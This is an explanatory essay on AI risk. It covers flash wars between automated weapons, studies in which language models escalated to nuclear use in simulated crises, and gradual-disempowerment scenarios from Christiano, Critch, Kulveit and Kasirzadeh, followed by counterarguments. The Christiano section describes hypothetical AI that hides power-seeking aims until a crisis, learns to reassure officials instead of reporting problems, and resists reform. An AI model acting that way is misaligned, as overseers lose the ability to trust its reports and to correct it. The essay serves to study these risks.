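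Each side can test its own software, but not how it will interact with the enemy's. Each system might behave sensibly until it interacts with the other, as happened with the two Amazon pricing programs that drove up the price of a book about flies.

Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait. Each country programs its drones to answer an attack with 90% of the force they detect, so any clash should die down. But in the confusion, each side's sensors overestimate the other's attacks by 20%. Each reply is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as strong as the attack before it, and after 40 replies the attacks are about 22 times as strong as the first. Leaders have 40 hours to notice and telephone each other if each reply takes an hour, but only 80 seconds if each takes two seconds.

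An exchange can stop trading when prices move too fast, but Scharre sees "no good way to do that" in war, where nobody has authority over both sides. Either country could limit how much force its own drones may use without approval. In this example, a limit on one side would stop the growth, but it would leave that side outgunned if the other really was attacking.

Physical distance also slows a war down. Scharre estimates that missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive, an exchange of missiles might last several hours, and even a lightning invasion would take days. Cyberattacks can take down infrastructure in seconds, so he expects people to hand control to AI much sooner in cyberwarfare. The argument is therefore most persuasive for cyberattacks and short-range drones, where the decision takes up much of the total time of an attack. A government facing long-range missiles gains little by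 deciding in two seconds instead of five minutes, unless it fears losing its own missiles before it can launch them.

### Fear of a surprise attack

Fear of a surprise attack can reinforce itself without any software. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could become victims of their expectations about each other. Each might attack because it fears an attack, and each knows that the other has the same fear. A small initial chance of war could then grow through a "multiplier" effect.

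A simple version uses the same sum as the model of falling share prices. Suppose each country thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. The other might also attack out of fear, and the chance of that is a fraction b of the total chance of attack that it sees from its side. If both countries reason this way, each puts the total chance of attack at

p = 5% + b × p, so p = 5% ÷ (1 − b).

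When b is 0.5, p is 10%. When b is 0.9, p is 50%, although neither country has become any more aggressive.

Whether a country then attacks depends on what it gains by striking first. Suppose it would lose 100 in a surprise attack by the other side, 40 if it struck first, and nothing if peace held. Striking first looks better once p is above 40%. If the country moves its missiles to submarines, where they are more likely to survive, it might lose only 60 in a surprise attack. It would then wait unless p was above about 67%.

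Scharre thinks better surveillance using AI could make surprise attacks harder to prepare and false alarms easier to check. But it could also lead a country to believe that its hidden missiles can be found. He considers it extremely unlikely that anyone could find and destroy them all, but a country that wrongly believes it is vulnerable may still build more weapons or feel pressure to launch early in a crisis.

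### The false alarm of 1983

Governments rely on warning systems to detect whether an attack has begun. Schelling points out in *The strategy of conflict* (1960) that such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. On a fixed budget, making one mistake rarer generally makes the other more common.

One night in September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Petrov knew the system was new and might not work. He also thought a country starting a nuclear war would launch far more than five missiles. He called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.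 The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the flash of a launch.

Petrov may have had better reason to doubt the alarm than he realised. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night was one in 10,000, and the new system raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. Then only about 9% of its alarms would have been real.

Scharre argued that an automated system would have followed its programming without checking whether the new satellite was reliable. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that a modern language model might understand the stakes and find a five-missile attack odd. Scharre accepted that it might, but asked how reliably it would do so. Developers have no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train or test it on.

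A computer can also receive bad information from people. In the 1980s, a Soviet system called VRYAN estimated the likelihood of a US attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. KGB officers were under pressure to file reports, so they fed it bogus data. Scharre would prefer to have an AI give reasons to think an alarm is false, such as a training tape loaded by mistake. An officer could then check each one.

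People don't always judge as well as Petrov did. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* also had only minutes, and they shot down an airliner. But Petrov could compare the alarm with the radar reports and his knowledge of nuclear strategy, which an officer who sees only a program's conclusion can't do.

### Early experiments with language models

Nobody can test an AI adviser in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model controlling all eight in each simulation. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and could take up to three a day in addition to sending messages. One scenario began calmly, one after an invasion and one after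 a cyberattack. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each of five models.

The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. Every model also built up its countries' armed forces. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10 to 26. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 occasionally used nuclear weapons, in about 0.2% of their actions or less, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

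The score makes some models look more dangerous than they were. Fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack, and GPT-4 averaged a score of almost 10 in the calm scenario without taking any violent action. The experiment also had no human players for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. All the teams played the same game, advising the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. They first recommended how to use a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

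GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. The models were poor at imitating individual people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious.

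### Twenty-one nuclear crises

These models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones in much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. They had 30 options, described only in words, ranging from complete surrender through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

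Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled almost three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude usually kept to its signals when the stakes were low, but most of its more extreme actions went further than it had signalled.

Payne also added accidents to the games. Any action at the nuclear level, even a threat, had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. If each side takes ten such actions with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. In the tournament, 86% of the games had at least one accident.

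The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games, counting a game against itself twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

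Tactical weapons are meant for military targets in the combat zone, while the strategic attacks in the game were aimed at cities. At least one side escalated as far as tactical use in 95% of games. Strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it deliberately in one of the three cases in the last column, on the fourth turn. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and a series of tactical strikes, but the accident rule turned both into all-out attacks.

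GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won 75% of games. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and used a nuclear weapon. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

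No model made a concession at any point in the tournament, although eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, even if only symbolically. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started, which made up about 7% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

### Did the game reward escalation?

The rules gave the models little reason to concede. After each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more extreme action. A big enough lead won the game, and deaths did not affect the score. Threats against cities gained less territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The models never saw the numbers attached to each action, but they could see how the territory changed. A player who wanted to win had good reason to do much of what these models did.

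Some of the scenarios also pushed them towards war. In the one where Gemini attacked deliberately, each side was told that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The fear that Schelling wanted to explain was therefore already in the instructions. In a different game with the same scenario, Claude noted significant gaps in its intelligence, much as Petrov had doubted his satellites. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions, but later escalated and won.

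The models were also playing characters, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic. This may partly explain the behavior that led Payne to call Gemini "The Madman". The roles can't explain all the differences between models, because each model played both leaders and kept much of its own style.

The tournament is therefore strong evidence that these models can escalate to nuclear war when given an alarming briefing, but it provides little evidence of what they would do without one. That result still matters because a real leader's briefing in a crisis might be just as alarming. Because the tournament had no human players, it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules.

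### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the game with single questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, including 76 about crises that might escalate. In each crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening force or using force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to the scenario, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

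In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7) of responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

This seems hard to reconcile with Payne's results, especially since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Game length explains part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would give a 28% chance over 16 turns. GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use in 64% of its games, so the rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the opponents' moves.

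The models often changed their answers. All five responses agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option in some responses and a non-nuclear one in others. Full agreement is a demanding test, since a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. But a leader who asked once couldn't tell whether the answer was the usual one. Consistency also doesn't imply caution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and chose nuclear use most often.

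The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the models' explanations referred to those policies. When the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by four to eight percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

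The fixed list of answers may have distorted some of the results. When the researchers repeated a few crisis questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it 19% of the time. The models' alternatives often combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The study also had no human answers for comparison.

### What fifty extra words can do

Wording can make a model calmer as well as more aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' calm scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. They tried lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Separately, they added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

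| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Added a summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asked the model to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The model took about six nuclear actions across ten simulations by default, but none when asked to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

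That conclusion is too strong to rest on results from one small model. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's open-ended games suggest that an opponent can exploit a model that is always restrained. Lowering the temperature doesn't necessarily improve a model's decisions either, because a model whose most likely answer is a nuclear threat will then give that answer almost every time.

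The experiment shows that an organisation can easily reduce escalation if it controls the AI's instructions. But a frightened officer could undo this by rewriting them during a crisis.

### From simulated leaders to military software

None of these experiments tests the flash-war argument directly. In the simulated crises between countries, all sides acted at the same time, so none could gain by reacting faster, and no human leader was trying to step in. The experiments also gave general models a whole country's powers, whereas the software in an air-defence battery can only fire at what it detects. That software might start a flash war even though it cannot consider a nuclear threat.

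The simulations are closer to the work of planning staffs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several US programmes that use language models to support military decisions. They include Thunderforge, which is meant to draft plans and test them in simulated wars, and Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that the company Scale AI adapted for military use.

Drinkall also ran 90 crisis simulations with public versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.9. Drinkall cautions that these results don't predict how models adapted for the military would behave. Military training might make a model more careful about the laws of war, or less likely to refuse a dangerous request. Armed forces would have to test the system they use, with its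 real instructions and data.

### Who makes the final decision?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed on human control in November 2024.

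These promises are hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but checking whether humans control a launch would mean inspecting another country's software and nuclear operations, which no government is likely to allow. Scharre thinks the promises are useful anyway, because automating a launch is a bad idea for a country whatever its rivals do. If he is right, countries are in a different position from the two firms in the game, which each gained by dropping human review.

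As with targeting, a person can keep the final decision and still have little influence over it. Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a reported attack. Software has summarised the evidence and drafted three options, each including a nuclear threat. The president can reject all three but has little time to think of a fourth, and automation bias makes rejection less likely. Jensen and colleagues warn that software that readily suggests nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal. Staff could require every list to include a concession, since the models in Payne's games never chose one.

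The promises also don't cover conventional weapons or cyberattacks. Automated drones could fight a battle that leaves a president facing a nuclear decision without any government having broken its promise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that countries could negotiate an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on a Cold War agreement about naval incidents. It could, for example, give governments a quick way to tell each other that a drone had fired by mistake. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one. A real government would also have to persuade its opponent that it was telling the truth.

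## Can many limited losses of control become permanent?

After each of the failures described so far, somebody outside the faulty system could step in. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the flash crash, lawmakers can change what pricing software may do, and the Pentagon can update its target lists. Even without a worse failure than these, a loss of control could become permanent if the people who would normally fix it also came to depend on software they can't direct.

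The supermarket chain that dismissed its buyers shows how this might begin. While its rivals still employ buyers, it can hire replacements from them. Once every chain has dismissed its buyers, there are no experienced buyers to hire and nobody to train new ones. The last chain to do this acts no worse than the first, but makes the decision much harder for all of them to reverse. People could still relearn the job, so the loss would be permanent only if something stopped them from trying. Four accounts of AI risk suggest what might stop them.

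### An economy that pursues what it can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Software can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count how often each method works. It can't learn in the same way how to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects machine learning to make AI much better at persuading Bob than at helping him decide.

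Suppose a police force asks AI to reduce reported crime. At first, the AI sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, and actual crime falls. When the easy gains run out, making crimes harder to report may lower the figure more than preventing them. Officials notice and add a survey of victims to the target, which helps for a while. Christiano expects such repairs to become too complicated for people, who then hand them to AI as well. That AI also needs a measurable target, such as how satisfied officials are with its reports, so it may learn to reassure them. Officials would then no longer find out about problems they could still act on.

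Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals oppose large attempts at reform. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really will be getting richer for a while.

Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Training keeps systems that score well, and a system that wanted influence would score well because good behaviour would earn it more responsibility. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. If it did so regularly, they might behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack gave them a better way to gain influence. As some automated systems failed, others would face conditions they hadn't been trained for and fail too. Control might also be lost without a visible disaster, and generals could discover the loss only when their orders had no effect.

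Like Sotala's and Karnofsky's arguments, that ending requires AI that seeks power, but the police example doesn't. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to, say, 100 billion AI "employees". They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop them. The first reason can apply even if the software is completely obedient, as it did for the supermarket, but the second applies only if the AI workforce has aims of its own.

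### Companies that can do without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) puts more of the blame on competition. In his story, managers start by using software to help run their companies. It works so well that they let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies can make deals with one another faster than with people, so mining, construction, energy and robotics companies increasingly trade among themselves. Critch calls the result a "production web", a network of companies that can keep operating without anything from outside it.

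People do well at first because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. But the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators with few records to audit. Competition law is based on harm to consumers, which is hard to prove when prices are low. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive.

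Critch tells several versions of this story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate too, and governments decide against a shutdown because it would mean civil war with the companies and the people who depend on them. All end the same way, because competition favours automation regardless of who automates first. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI might therefore achieve little, just as one of the two firms in the earlier game couldn't sustain human review on its own.

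The weakest step in Critch's story is the one from companies getting rich to their customers dying. If every company reliably served its owners, the owners would be unlikely to let it use up the air they breathe. In the story, each company's real objective is a huge, opaque set of numbers left over from training, which only roughly amounts to "maximise production". So the disaster requires misaligned interests as well as competition. It also involves a little recursive self-improvement, since one company's software upgrades the management software, but the slower versions of the story don't depend on an intelligence explosion.

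### Why institutions have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. A less visible reason, which the paper suggests may matter more, is that these institutions can't function without people. Pay makes up about 60% of the US economy's output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideas need living believers, so a movement that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

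As AI replaces workers, officials and audiences, institutions can ignore people with fewer consequences. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be better off than ever but have less say. Suppose total spending in an economy is 100 units, of which households spend 70. Total spending then grows to 1,000 units, of which households spend 140. Households are twice as well off, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 14%, so companies have much less reason to care what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

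The failure of one institution can weaken the others that would normally correct it. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can use their money to influence both, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If AI makes some companies richer and workers poorer, the companies can spend more on lobbying and the workers less. People who rely on AI for friendship may also oppose restrictions on it. Because each loss makes the next one harder to resist, Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be effectively irreversible.

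Their best-documented example of culture spreading through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. However, Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually modify their chatbots to prevent such behaviour, so the example also shows people noticing and correcting a problem.

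### From taxing wages to taxing AI profits

To illustrate Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state, suppose a government taxes wages and profits at 30%. AI then doubles the economy but takes over most of the work. The government can spend one unit of money either on training workers, which would raise wages by 10%, or on a power station for AI companies, which would raise profits by 2%.

| | Before | After |
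|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Total tax | 30 | 60 |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Extra tax from training workers | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Extra tax from the power station | 0.24 | 1.08 |

Once AI takes over the work, training people no longer brings in more money than it costs, but building a power station now does. A finance minister who only wants to balance the budget would therefore move money from training to power stations, without wishing anyone harm.

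Many people would now need benefits, which the government could easily afford. Kulveit and colleagues point out that benefits solve the economic problem by making people rely more heavily on the state just as the state needs them less. The government would no longer depend on their taxes, so a general strike, which would once have stopped most of what it taxed, would hardly affect its budget.

Governments also have to keep the police and the army loyal, because their members can refuse orders. An automated security force might not refuse, and with enough surveillance it could break up protests before they grew. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored or weakened them would have less to fear.

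The closest real cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states can ignore their citizens more easily and use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. They also credit the need for educated workers with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Norway is a counterexample, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also keep their political influence without working, although they have working relatives and most workers expect to retire. Relying less on citizens' taxes therefore weakens one reason for governments to serve people, and the result depends on how strong the other reasons are.

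### A society that recovers less each time

In all three accounts, the economy can keep growing while people lose control of it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a society that breaks down instead. It distinguishes "decisive" risks, which come from a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

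Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 called the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos have made people doubt everything they see. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggling with crises and broken infrastructure at home can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

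In a simple model, the order of events can matter more than their size. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience. Each incident removes 8 points, and people restore 5 of them before the next one. After 20 incidents, 40 points are left. A cyberattack that removes 40 points, which the society could have survived at the start, would then cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh also expects society to become worse at repairing itself. If people restore half a point less after each incident, the same attack causes a collapse after only 11 incidents. If they restored all 8 points every time, the danger would not build up.

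Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is evidence for fast contagion and against permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk also includes temporary recoveries, so the disagreement is about whether societies recover as fast as the damage accumulates.

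### How much would AI have to be able to do?

None of these accounts requires a single superintelligent machine, but most require AI far more capable than trading or targeting software.

| Account | Why people can't reverse it | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable targets | They can't tell what has gone wrong, and attempts at reform meet opposition | Beat people at reaching measurable goals across most institutions |
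| Christiano, systems that seek influence | The systems resist, or too many fail at once | Understand the world, make plans and hide its aims |
| Critch, the production web | They depend on companies that can defend themselves | Replace managers and engineers, and run factories that make almost anything |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer need them | Outcompete people at nearly all mental work |
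| Kasirzadeh | Damage has outrun repair | It varies, and many limited systems could contribute |

Christiano's scenario about measurable targets could involve narrow systems. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* interprets that part of his essay as a story about increasingly powerful special-purpose AI. But the scenario would require such systems in government, business, policing and the media, and some would have to be better at persuading people than people are at resisting persuasion.

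Kasirzadeh's argument comes closest to the failures described in earlier sections. She writes that it also covers narrower AI, provided that AI has extreme and uncontrollable abilities in particular areas. Chin likewise rates the competence that AI needs for a gradual loss of control as "variable". A pricing program or a trading algorithm could be one of many sources of damage. But the 2040 scenario involves more than narrow tools, since it also includes AI agents that run much of industry and AI that helps small laboratories design pathogens.

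The accounts that depend on AI replacing people require the most capable AI. The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) finds that the share of income going to workers falls towards zero in the long run, but assumes AI that can do all economically valuable work. Even then, people may keep some jobs, and their pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Their share shrinks because the rest of the economy keeps growing. If AI could do only half of all jobs, employers would still need people for the other half, and those people could strike. AI already does much of the programming at the companies that build it, but hospitals, farms and courts still need people for most of their work.

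### Would human owners stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument unconvincing because people who earn no wages may still own shares. A small fraction of people would own assets that brought in a large income, so companies would still have human owners to serve. But the objection also implies that most people would own very little. They could lose their influence to other people and be no better placed to regain it than if they had lost it to AI.

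The owners might also lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year, mostly through new companies, while an investor's older holdings grow by 20%. After ten years, the investor is six times as rich, but their share of the economy has fallen by more than half.

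Ownership also depends on other people, or machines, respecting it. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared future human owners to kings who lost absolute power and became figureheads. He accepted that human property might survive, partly because keeping people alive would be very cheap. A co-author who debated a critic on the paper's discussion page expected the critic's assumption about AI rights to fail first. If AI systems could own property themselves, human owners would face competitors that never retire or die.

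Kulveit argues more broadly in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) that when economists model a world with human-level AI, they change a few numbers but assume society keeps its present structure. His argument is a good reason to doubt a model that takes property rights for granted. It is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of disempowerment, because nobody knows who would end up with power if the structure of society could change that much.

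### Would people let it happen?

People who are losing their jobs or freedoms usually resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they neglect conflict, political movements and the possibility that a trend will reverse. He expects people who depend on AI companies to form one political bloc and people who have lost out to form another. Fear of advanced AI could also change its development before it arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

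The resilience model leads to collapse if damage makes people less able to respond, but it can lead to recovery if damage makes them more determined to. Suppose each incident alarms people, so that they restore half a point more after the next one. With that small change, resilience never falls below 89.5 points and starts to rise again with the eighth incident.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. The accounts do mention resistance, but as something that would fail. Christiano predicts poorly directed populist movements and says that countries which slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. In Critch's account, governments consider a shutdown, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss how surveillance could prevent protests. But the accounts mostly lack a careful argument that resistance would fail everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI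 very differently. A country can also be poorer than its neighbours for decades without being conquered, and one that kept people in charge could help others rebuild what they had lost.

There is some historical evidence for both sides. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect; later reforms achieved more. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) points out that Marx was right about pressure on wages and growing concentrations of power but wrong to predict a crisis. Liberal institutions, including democratic government, steered industrial countries away from the worst outcomes, and wages are now far higher than in Marx's day.

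Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those institutions worked because factories and armies needed people. Almost every successful reform happened when workers could strike and soldiers could refuse to fight, so we can't learn much from history about what happens when they no longer have that power. But those reforms suggest that people can win a lot while they still have it. Hollywood writers did so in 2023, when they went on strike partly to demand protection from AI.

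More recent evidence comes from local votes on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In November 2026, voters in many American towns rejected them.

These votes are evidence that the public doesn't always stay passive, and they support Jedlička's claim that people can organise before AI is powerful enough to stop them. But opponents mainly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, not to losing control of AI. Those problems are local and easier to notice than an extra €2 on a tank of petrol. If enough towns refused data centers, for whatever reason, they might still slow AI down, although a company can often build somewhere else. Towns also can't vote on how AI is used elsewhere, such as whether a bank in another state lets software decide who gets a loan.

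## Which assumptions do the arguments depend on?

The arguments that limited losses of control could become permanent draw on six premises, though few need all six. For each premise, the table shows what would make it false and what could still go wrong if it is false.

| Premise | What would make it false | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Competition outweighs coordination | Rules or customers make carelessness cost more than it saves | An accident at one careless firm, or a power-seeking AI from a single developer |
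| Systems' aims differ from ours in ways that matter | Training gets close enough to what people want, and owners answer for harm to others | A software fault like Knight Capital's, or a flash war between systems that each follow orders |
| People can't check or step in in time | Automatic limits cap the damage before anyone has to react | Slow losses, such as high prices or growing dependence |
| Failures spread between systems | Systems are separate, or different enough not to fail together | One failure in the wrong place, such as a strike on a school |
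| Correction fails | People find the cause and change the system | Great harm the first time something goes wrong |
| The result can't be reversed | People keep the skills, alternatives and authority to take decisions back | Short and lasting losses of control |

If the first five are true together, the likely result is a lasting loss of control. The sixth would make it irreversible.

### Could rivals agree to be careful?

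In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that companies often compete by cutting corners on safety. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners did so while other people suffered much of the harm. Regulators ended this competition by making the companies pay for poor safety.

The essay's modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, whereas Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. These are only three companies, but they show that carelessness doesn't always help a company compete.

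Social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Harm from pricing software is also hard to prove. A car crash happens at a known time and place and involves a car whose manufacturer is known, but a driver who pays €2 too much for petrol may never suspect the software.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that countries will race to adopt unsafe AI, because most accidents would happen in the country that adopted it. They compare AI adoption with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one for nuclear weapons. But they explicitly leave out military AI, where the premise about competition is strongest.

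Companies might also agree to slow down. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a game-theory analysis by MIT and Columbia researchers that found rival AI firms could slow down if they trusted each other and were transparent. Transparency may be hard to achieve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued during a pause could take the lead.

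### How different do a system's aims have to be?

Many arguments depend on the assumption that AI systems would pursue their goals relentlessly, which Grace (2022) questions in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The robot could tidy reliably without looking for strange new ways to get a tidy house. Buyers might prefer such systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

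The goals might also be short-term. A system whose goal is to win its current chess game has no reason to spend the game gathering resources to become a better player. Even for long-term goals, taking over the world may be a poor method because it takes so much effort. Grace notes that controlling the universe would help her find romance but would not be a sensible first step.

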